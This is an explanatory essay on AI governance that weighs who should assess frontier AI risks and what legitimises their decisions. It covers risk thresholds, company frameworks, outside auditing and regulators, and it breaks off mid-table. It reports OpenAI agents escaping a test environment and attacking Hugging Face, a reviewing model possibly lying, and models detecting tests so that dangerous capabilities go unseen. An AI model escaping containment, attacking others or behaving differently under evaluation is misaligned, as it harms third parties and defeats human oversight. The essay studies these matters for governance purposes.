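# Who Should Assess Frontier AI Risks, and What Gives Their Judgement Public Legitimacy

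## What a frontier AI risk assessment involves and what legitimacy means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the companies' work to build them. One such model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a marketing campaign, though nobody designed it specifically for any of these. Which models qualify changes over time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples. A year later, the experts who drafted the European Union's safety code for such models gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have also overtaken.

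Somebody has to judge whether each new frontier AI model is safe enough to build and release. Companies now mostly judge their own models, with some help from outside evaluators and growing attention from governments. Arguments about this arrangement mix a technical question (whether the judgement is any good) with a political one (why anybody else should accept it).

Assessors concentrate on a fairly short list of harms. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a template for company safety policies that draws mainly on the third draft of the EU code. The template lists four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it; and harmful manipulation. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted by Emergo by UL, is broader. It also includes serious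 damage to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so discrimination or a general loss of trust could count too.

### From a list of harms to a decision

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety rules, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describe a procedure that can be summarized in five steps.

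Assessors first choose which harms to examine. Companies that sign the Code promise to examine a fixed set of risks and to look for others, using what they know about the model, similar models and past incidents. Older industries have methods for this. Chemical engineers apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to a plant's design and ask what would happen at each deviation. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, doubt that such methods carry over easily to AI, because engineers developed them for bounded machines. They also find that companies look mostly at what a model can do and much less at how people will access it and what they will connect it to.

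Next, the assessors map the chain of events by which the model could lead to each harm. Ziosi and colleagues sketch a chain for ransomware, in which criminals use AI to collect the email addresses of small firms, write the malware and draft convincing messages. At each step, the assessors ask how much the model reduces the time or skill the attacker needs. To quantify the risk, they first need to know how often such attacks succeed without AI.

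Next, testers may ask the model sets of questions, try to provoke it into dangerous behaviour, or run "uplift" studies, which measure how much further people get with the model's help. The results are evidence about the model and only indirectly about harm, so in the fourth step the assessors combine them with the risk model to estimate how probable and severe the harm is. The Code leaves the format of this estimate open. A company may, for example, write "moderate" or "critical", fill in a grid ("unlikely", "high impact"), or give a percentage range and a range of damage in euros.

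Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under the Code, it may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for weak tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that users get round. If the risk is too high, the company has to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the procedure. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies' own frameworks often omit the safety margin.

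Risk assessment in the strict sense means identifying what harm could happen and estimating how likely it is and how bad it would be. Deciding that the risk is tolerable is a separate step called risk acceptance, although people disagree about whether assessors can keep value judgements out of the assessment.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A company should decide how much risk is acceptable before it sees the risk estimate. Otherwise, as Koessler and colleagues point out, it has a strong incentive to call any estimate acceptable.

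The line can be a risk threshold, a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm. The American aviation regulator wants any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries use two limits like this. When a risk falls between them, the operator must keep reducing it until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

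A capability threshold, by contrast, is a stated ability of a model that triggers safeguards or a halt. For example, a company might say that it will add extra protections before releasing any model that can guide an untrained person through making a known biological weapon. This threshold does not include a probability or a number of deaths.

Koessler and colleagues thought in 2024 that risk thresholds and capability thresholds should be used together. A company would set a risk threshold, use a risk model to find the capability that would push the risk past it, and then watch for that capability, since testers can measure capabilities far more reliably than anyone can estimate risk. Practice has only partly followed this proposal. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues still found companies using capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk, often with little attention to how likely the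 harm is. The Code asks for an estimate of probability and severity, but it lets companies define their risk tiers by capabilities alone.

The substitution matters because the same ability is more dangerous in some circumstances than in others. The risk depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. A capability threshold that ignores these factors may be too strict or too lax, and it is hard to tell which. Harms to fundamental rights may not show up in a capability test at all.

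Probabilities would not remove the need for judgement. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert meeting at the AI Action Summit, records the participants' view that setting any threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, and so involves value judgements that a number can hide.

### What half a death a year leaves open

In an invented case, assessors worry about one kind of biological attack, which would kill 1,000 people. They estimate a 2% chance that some group seriously tries it in a given year, a 20% chance that such a group obtains a working agent, and a 25% chance that it then releases the agent. Tests suggest that a new model would raise the chance of obtaining a working agent from 20% to 30%.

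Yearly chance before release: 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.10%

Yearly chance after release: 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.15%

Added expected deaths: (0.0015 − 0.0010) × 1,000 = 0.5 a year

This is both a 50% increase in risk and one extra attack every 2,000 years. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But even people who agree on the size of the increase cannot tell from it whether to release the model.

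It matters who bears the risk. If the danger falls evenly on eight billion people, each person's yearly risk of death rises by about 6 in 100 billion, far below the limit of 1 in a million a year that many regulators set for individuals. If the only plausible target is a city of 500,000, each resident's added risk is exactly 1 in a million. Regulators often set a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. For events with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable levels between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. The invented release adds 5 in 10,000, which is 500 times the loosest of these. Regulators set those limits for things like tunnels and the transport of dangerous goods, so they aren't binding here, but they show that whether half an expected death looks trivial or outrageous depends on which familiar standard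 is applied.

The benefits probably go to different people from those who bear the risks. The company earns revenue and its customers get a better tool. The model might also speed up medical research and save 50 lives a year. A simple count of lives would then favour release, even though the people saved may not be the same people who would be killed. Maritime regulators adopted a figure from aviation for how much benefit outweighs one death, and measured the benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect the value of a basic scientific advance.

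Some approaches to risk also treat consent as a separate reason to accept a risk. A test pilot agrees to the danger of the job, but the residents of the target city may never have heard of the model, let alone agreed to its risks, and lowering the estimate to 0.05 deaths would not change that.

Perhaps the most awkward question is how far anyone can trust the estimate. The tests inform only the middle of its three figures. The 2% is a guess about how many attackers there are and what they intend, and governments have intelligence on this that companies lack. The release adds 2.5 deaths a year if the true figure is 10%, and 0.05 if it is 0.2%. There are few past incidents to check against, and a company that wants a low estimate can pick defensible assumptions that produce one. The tests have also become less reliable. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, whose summary the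 blog barnoldlaw (2026) reprints, models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

The baseline for measuring added risk is also a choice. Suppose ten models are released in succession, each adds 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, and each company compares its model only with the previous one. Every company reports the same half an expected death, although the yearly chance of an attack has risen from 0.10% to 0.60% over the ten releases. Ziosi and colleagues raise this concern about actual practice because developers measure added risk against different and shifting baselines.

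### Two senses of legitimacy

Whoever settles these matters decides for people who took no part, which raises the question of legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes two senses of the word. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a body has the right to decide. The sociologist Max Weber used the word in this way, and traced the belief to tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legal rules. Researchers can measure this belief with surveys or by watching what people do. A body has normative legitimacy if good reasons support its claim to the right to decide for others, whatever people believe.

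Philosophers disagree about which reasons are good enough. John Locke held that nobody could come under another's political power without consenting to it. Joseph Raz held that an authority is normally justified if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than they would by deciding for themselves. A panel of excellent scientists might pass Raz's test without consulting anyone, but a follower of Locke would still ask who authorised it. Both philosophers had rulers in mind, and an AI company issues no commands to the public. But it decides which dangers strangers will live with, so the question of legitimacy applies to it at least in a looser form.

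Two invented bodies show that perceived and normative legitimacy can differ. In the first case, an admired founder sets up a safety board for his company, and polls find that 80% of the public trust it to decide. He picks the members, they see only the results he chooses to show them, and they have never refused a release. The board has high perceived legitimacy but very little normative legitimacy. The second body is a public agency with a clear legal mandate, competent staff, full access to the models and a good record, and anyone can challenge its decisions in court. A false story spreads that the industry pays its staff, and most people stop believing that it has any right to decide. On most accounts of normative legitimacy, the agency has as much as it had before the story spread, but it may no longer be able to get anyone to listen.

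A survey therefore cannot show that an assessor deserves its authority, and a well-designed assessor may still fail to win acceptance. The two senses of legitimacy are related, though. The political theorist David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that their believing in it is not enough.

### Where legitimacy might come from

Political scientists who study the European Union distinguish three sources of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf identified input legitimacy, which depends on who had a say, and output legitimacy, which depends on how well the resulting policies solve problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process is efficient and transparent, whether decision-makers are accountable, and whether organised groups get a hearing.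 In an AI risk assessment, input legitimacy would depend on who helped set the threshold, throughput legitimacy on whether outsiders could check the tests and the reasoning, and output legitimacy on whether the decisions kept people safe.

Scharpf concluded that the EU had to rely on output because Europeans lacked the shared identity that input requires. The people exposed to frontier AI, whose harms can cross any border, share even less of an identity. But output is harder to rely on here. In the invented case, with a 0.15% chance of attack each year, more than 98% of decades would pass without one, so a careless assessor and a careful one would usually have the same clean record. Legitimacy therefore depends more on who had a say and how the process ran. However, *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) argues that a good process, though indispensable, cannot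 substitute for input or output.

People who agree on these terms still disagree about three things. The first is how political expert assessment is, and in particular whether specialists can produce an estimate before values affect the answer. The second is whether public participation makes a judgement legitimate, in either sense of the word. The third is whether AI companies need a social licence, a term from mining that means continuing acceptance by the people an activity affects, beyond legal permission. A mine's neighbours can refuse that acceptance, but a model used worldwide may have no comparable group.

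## The case for assessment by developers with outside evaluators

The argument for letting AI companies assess their own models starts with the access and control that they have and outsiders lack. They hold the models, including unreleased ones, and employ the people who trained them. They can look up training records and the latest test results, and if a result alarms them, they can stop a training run the same day. On this view, companies should assess their own models, and outside evaluators should check the work so that the public doesn't have to take it on trust.

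Unreleased models show how much the inside position can matter. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast its models were improving. They put the pace since October 2025 at about twice that of the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone who looked only at released models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

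Speed matters too, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. In-house testers can feed their results straight into repairs and test again before release. Companies do sometimes act on what they find. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training after a run of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved.

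Secrecy is another reason to use outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It proposes to let evaluators see far more than the public can and then publish their evidence and conclusions.

These are good reasons for developers and outside evaluators to estimate the risk, but much weaker reasons for them to decide whether it is acceptable. The engineer who designed a bridge may know better than anyone how likely it is to fall, but that doesn't entitle her to decide how much danger the town should accept.

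### From a test result to a release

A company safety framework is a published policy for turning test results into decisions. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Twelve companies published frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

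In the model they graded against, a company first sets a risk threshold, called its risk tolerance. It then picks a measurable proxy for the danger, such as a score on a test of weapons knowledge, and another for how well the safeguards work. If the danger measure crosses its threshold, the safeguard measure has to reach a matching threshold. If it doesn't, the company pauses development or release until the safeguards improve.

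The invented biological case from the previous section shows how the two measures connect. The new model there added 0.5 expected deaths a year. Suppose that the company's limit is 0.2, and that stopping a given share of would-be attackers removes the same share of the added risk. The safeguards then have to stop at least 60% of them:

0.5 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.2 deaths a year

The company holds the model back if testers posing as attackers get past the safeguards more than 40% of the time, so the safeguards must stop at least 60% of attempts. If the limit were 0.05 deaths, they would have to stop 90%. Engineers can work out these percentages only after somebody has chosen the limit.

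Most companies don't state how much risk they will tolerate. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and their thresholds often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies it. But since the tolerance is unstated, regulators and the public have no figure to dispute.

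Overall grades were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The graders calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best competitor's practice on each of the 65 criteria. They call this the peer ceiling.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
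| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision. Companies could most easily borrow from older industries here, since governance needs no new science. Yet most frameworks leave unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%. Anthropic got 75% for describing a similar post in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% each for mentioning something close. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. OpenAI does have a Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2026) named as the overseer of the company's review after its agents attacked another firm in July 2026.

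These percentages measure documents, and a company might behave better or worse than its framework promises. The graders mostly checked whether a commitment existed, without judging how good it was. They also took their benchmark from a framework led by a colleague at SaferAI, the nonprofit that did the grading. The scores date from 2025, and companies revise these policies, sometimes weakening them without explanation. Still, the grades support the narrower conclusion that when a framework uses phrases like "may consider" about something as serious as a pause, outsiders can hardly predict what the company will do or show afterwards that it broke its word. Such wording is also a problem for California's law, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

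In a November 2026 disagreement about the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research in Anthropic's policy, an outsider supplied the evidence and interpreted the threshold, but Anthropic kept the decision on whether it had been crossed. After METR published its estimate, Cotra wrote in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic appeared to her to have crossed it already. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

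### What outside evaluators can and can't add

Outside evaluators bring knowledge of particular fields, such as biology, and think of tests that the company's staff did not. They can also judge whether the evidence behind a company's claims is good enough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is an example. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied heavily on unpublished material, including internal test suites and a survey of how staff used the company's models. Readers of the risk report alone had only Anthropic's summary of this material, but METR had seen some of it through other work and tried to mark where its own conclusions depended on it.

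Testing is the weak point, no matter who does it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research described how hard it is to know whether results hold outside the exact setting of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said results become less accurate as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system, and then to many systems working together. An independent evaluator may be more honest about these limits than a company, but independence does not improve the tests.

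Most outside assessors also work only from public information and released products, as Brundage and colleagues describe. When a company grants more access, it usually does so under a private contract and has a large say in the timing, the scope and what gets published. Brundage and colleagues want audits that include access to the model's internals, training and governance records, and interviews with staff. The auditors would examine the company as a whole, since a model can cause harm before it is released.

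To tell readers how far to trust an audit, they propose four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 is the best that evaluators do now. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly speak about one particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI generally.
- Level 2 involves more unpublished information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
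- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

The level describes confidence in the audit, not the safety of the company. A level 2 audit could find that a company is dangerous, and a company could pass a level 1 audit because the auditors didn't look closely. Many of the paper's dozens of contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or hope to, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more audits. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and they do recommend a watchdog for auditors like themselves.

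Cotra doubts that the field needs auditing first, because AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too vague to verify or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure that risk. An accountant, by contrast, can check a company's books because the company has made definite claims in a standard form. Cotra would rather have outsiders produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Scientists elsewhere could then draw their own conclusions, competitors could copy what works, and everyone could see which evaluators were good. Brundage and colleagues partly anticipate her objection, since they want auditors to set their own criteria instead of checking whatever the company has chosen. But their plan relies on confidential access with published summaries, while Cotra's depends on readers being able to see the evidence.

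### Six days at OpenAI

The fullest test of outside scrutiny so far followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood published a joint 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

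METR's joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually open about its terms. Two METR staff and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they kept finding gaps in the data. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, designed to catch every agent on the main message board the agents had used. The two sets overlapped and came to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Their work improved the record, and OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting them back.

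But OpenAI could have refused at each stage. Both sides agreed on seven questions in advance, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover whether the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had argued a month earlier that a full investigation should trace misbehaviour back to the training that produced it and assess whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not the causes in their training.

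METR took no payment, as is its policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It needed the models because a small team could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in that time. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, did much of the reading. METR noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. The investigators could not question the main model involved in the incident because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it.

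OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. For example, METR's private report to the company had over 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to thirty. METR could say when important redactions had occurred, and it states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions beyond the redactions it noted. OpenAI's comments also led the investigators to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

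The investigators admit in a footnote that their judgement in drafting and redacting was affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in after the next incident. They stand by their findings, and nothing in the public record contradicts them. Still, an evaluator who takes no fee can depend on the company for the next invitation.

OpenAI says in its report that the outsiders' work informed its own analysis, and that it also hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Anyone who read both reports in August therefore had an independent account of the agents' behaviour, but only OpenAI's own account of how well it was fixing the problem.

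### Who decides what evaluators publish

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development and committed his company to embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, so they can watch training and talk to staff. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

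A weaker promise followed on 29 September, when executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to NPR, they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The one-page accord is voluntary and does not specify how evaluators should work, who should choose them or what they may publish.

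Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The bar on working at two companies would protect secrets but make it harder for an evaluator to notice that one company's practices are much worse than another's.

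Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It said it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they had learned how its models work. OpenAI denied seeking to approve whole reports and said it only redacted confidential information.

On 15 October Anthropic published clearer terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees got company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. This access excluded customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

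METR is in the top of three tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier do narrow studies and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that was reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August risk report, started in the bottom tier. Anthropic may well be right that newcomers make mistakes, but a company doesn't need the power to block a report to correct them.

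METR's November study of Anthropic's research shows that broad redaction rights can keep important evidence from readers even when evaluators are free to state their conclusions. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. By Cotra's standard, readers had to trust METR's judgement where they most needed to check it. The project began before the embedding programme, and its terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information, so it doesn't show how the narrower October terms will work.

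OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. If companies use the accord this way, its vague wording could replace the stronger promises that preceded it.

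### The conflict of interest

Critics object that the company under assessment chooses its assessors, controls their access and sometimes pays them. A columnist in the Financial Express compares this to a drug company that funds a trial, picks the investigators and decides which results to publish. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside.

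Critics have a good example in Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture, which works through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic funds the work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. An open letter by evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic in any strict sense, but it plainly has a reason to stay on good terms.

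Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

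The developers' reply is strongest on secrecy. McCandlish accepted that the redactions in METR's November study made it harder for others to check. But he argued that explaining what was speeding up Anthropic's research would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. Critics who fear rapid progress should take this reason seriously. However, it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material it really applies to. The columnist in the Financial Express suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold. This would keep dangerous details private without leaving the decision to the company.

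Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. A separate body, like the one that oversees the accountants of listed companies in the United States, would audit the auditors and could take away their accreditation. Government would give final approval to its standards. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, sees a danger in official lists of evaluators. He says in Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?* that if society lets only twenty organisations evaluate models, it will miss problems that ordinary users could have reported.

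Suppose these remedies worked, and a fully independent auditor reached the highest assurance level. In the invented biological case, she could confirm that the model adds 0.5 deaths a year and that the safeguards stop 60% of attackers. She could then certify that the company had kept to its limit of 0.2. Under the audit proposal, she would compare the company with its own policies, the applicable regulations and industry best practice. If neither the regulations nor the rest of the industry sets a limit, she can only check the company against the limit it picked itself.

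## The case for assessment by public authorities and scientific panels

A public authority could set the limit on how much risk frontier AI companies may impose. Governments already do this in many dangerous industries, where officials decide how much risk the public should bear and each company has to show that it stays within the limit. People who want the same for frontier AI would have scientists estimate the risk and let officials who answer to voters and courts decide whether to accept it.

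### Scientists estimate, officials decide

This division of labour owes much to an American dispute about chemicals. By the early 1980s, critics were challenging US agencies' decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and many other substances, and the agencies often struggled to explain the science behind those decisions. Congress ordered a study, which became the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The study committee's fourteen members were mostly academics and consultants, but also included people from a chemical company and the car workers' union.

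The encyclopedia entry *Risk Assessment, Risk Management* describes the committee's framework as having three parts: research, risk assessment and risk management. Researchers might find, for example, that high doses of a food additive cause tumours in rats. Assessors would then estimate how many cancers to expect at the doses people actually eat. An official would choose between a ban, a limit and a warning label, considering the cost of each and what the public will accept.

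Keeping the last two steps apart makes it harder to hide a political choice inside a scientific estimate. An official who wants to allow the additive can't lower the estimate of cancers and has to say openly that she accepts them. A toxicologist who wants a ban shouldn't inflate the estimate to get one. Critics doubt that anyone can separate the two steps so cleanly, but the idea has been very influential. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) still treated the 1983 report as the first statement of the standard approach.

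According to the letter that accompanied its report, the committee recommended no radical changes in who performed assessments, because the basic problem was incomplete data and reorganisation would not supply what was missing. Likewise, a new AI agency without better intelligence about attackers would still be guessing at the 2% in the invented biological case.

### Why a company shouldn't choose the limit

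The economic argument for public limits is that a company doesn't bear the full cost of a disaster. Suppose a company has assets of $50 billion and wants to release a model that will earn it $200 million. The release carries a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion.

Expected cost to everyone: 0.001 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion

Expected cost to the company: at most 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

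The company gains at least $150 million, but society as a whole loses unless other people gain more than $800 million from the model. This can happen even if the managers are careful and honest. Stricter liability would help with smaller accidents, but a court can't collect more than the company owns.

Koessler and colleagues point out that if competing companies each measure their added risk against the models they expect from their rivals, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A common limit would stop companies from using their rivals' expected behaviour to justify their own. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as ultimately "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, though they encourage companies to start experimenting without waiting for regulators.

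A company is a poor judge of how much risk it should take because other people would bear the harm of a catastrophe. This doesn't quite show that a government would be a good judge, since the official who approves a release wouldn't bear that harm either. But she has a duty to the people who would, and they can vote her party out or challenge her decision in court.

### How other authorities set their limits

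Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight-hour, sounds like a measurement but comes from a target and a round number. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, the target is less than one accident per 10 million hours from all the aircraft's systems together. Engineers then assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and divide the target equally among them:

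1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour

If there were 1,000 such conditions, the limit for each would be one in 10 billion. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose AI model, so an AI regulator could copy the target but would not know how many conditions to divide it among.

The American aviation regulator, the FAA, also gives manufacturers some freedom in how they show that they comply with the law. Its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable method and lets a manufacturer propose another. The FAA also does not require a probability where nobody can calculate one. For example, evacuations happen for too many different reasons to estimate how likely a failure of the emergency exits is to matter, so the FAA requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations for the exits instead. This approach may be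 a better model for AI than the one-in-a-billion standard.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, covers a much wider range of dangers. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives these limits:

| Risk | Limit per year |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker | Intolerable above 1 in 1,000 |
| Death of a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them for society's benefit | Intolerable above 1 in 10,000 |
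| Death of any individual | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 |

The last limit came from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where several large industrial installations were close to people's homes. After Parliament discussed reports on the danger and the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE based its general limit on the level of risk they had accepted. The limit therefore has some democratic authority, but it reflects what one set of ministers would tolerate, and no scientist could have derived it.

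HSE calls its figures guidelines and says that the limits for individuals "rarely bite". Even in construction, workers' yearly risk of death in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit. Public concern often matters more. Domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, which HSE would normally call broadly acceptable, but HSE took firm action because some landlords were endangering tenants by skipping cheap safety checks. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government proposed licensing providers of adventure activities, although the historical death rate was low. The proposal won support in a public consultation, and licensing began in 1996.

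HSE's limits lead to different conclusions in the hypothetical AI case. The added risk to each resident of the target city is right at the edge of what HSE considers broadly acceptable. But the added chance of an attack, 1 in 2,000 per year, is two and a half times HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people. An authority would have to decide which limit matters more for AI, or set a new one.

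HSE says that its limit for large accidents applies directly only to major industrial installations. A guide to nuclear risk published by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, also says that different industries need not have precisely the same limits. Even within industry, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how people use these targets in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. Some experts at the AI Action Summit meeting described by the OECD doubted that nuclear and aviation methods suit AI, because it is new, keeps changing and has so many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. That is a fair reply about novelty, but it doesn't address the number of uses.

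It may therefore make more sense to borrow other industries' institutions than their numerical risk limits. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk while companies must prove they meet it. A nuclear operator can't build or run a plant without a licence, and the regulator can withdraw it. The limits vary by country. The United States requires the yearly risk of core damage to stay below 1 in 10,000 per reactor, and France's limit is ten times stricter. Behrens and Özcan also note that such systems often arrived late. The United States introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the collapse of the Teton dam in 1976.

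### Who assesses AI for the public

Few public bodies that assess frontier AI have anything like a nuclear regulator's powers.

| Body | Who appoints it | Access to models | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government; it belongs to the science department | What companies agree to give, sometimes before release | No |
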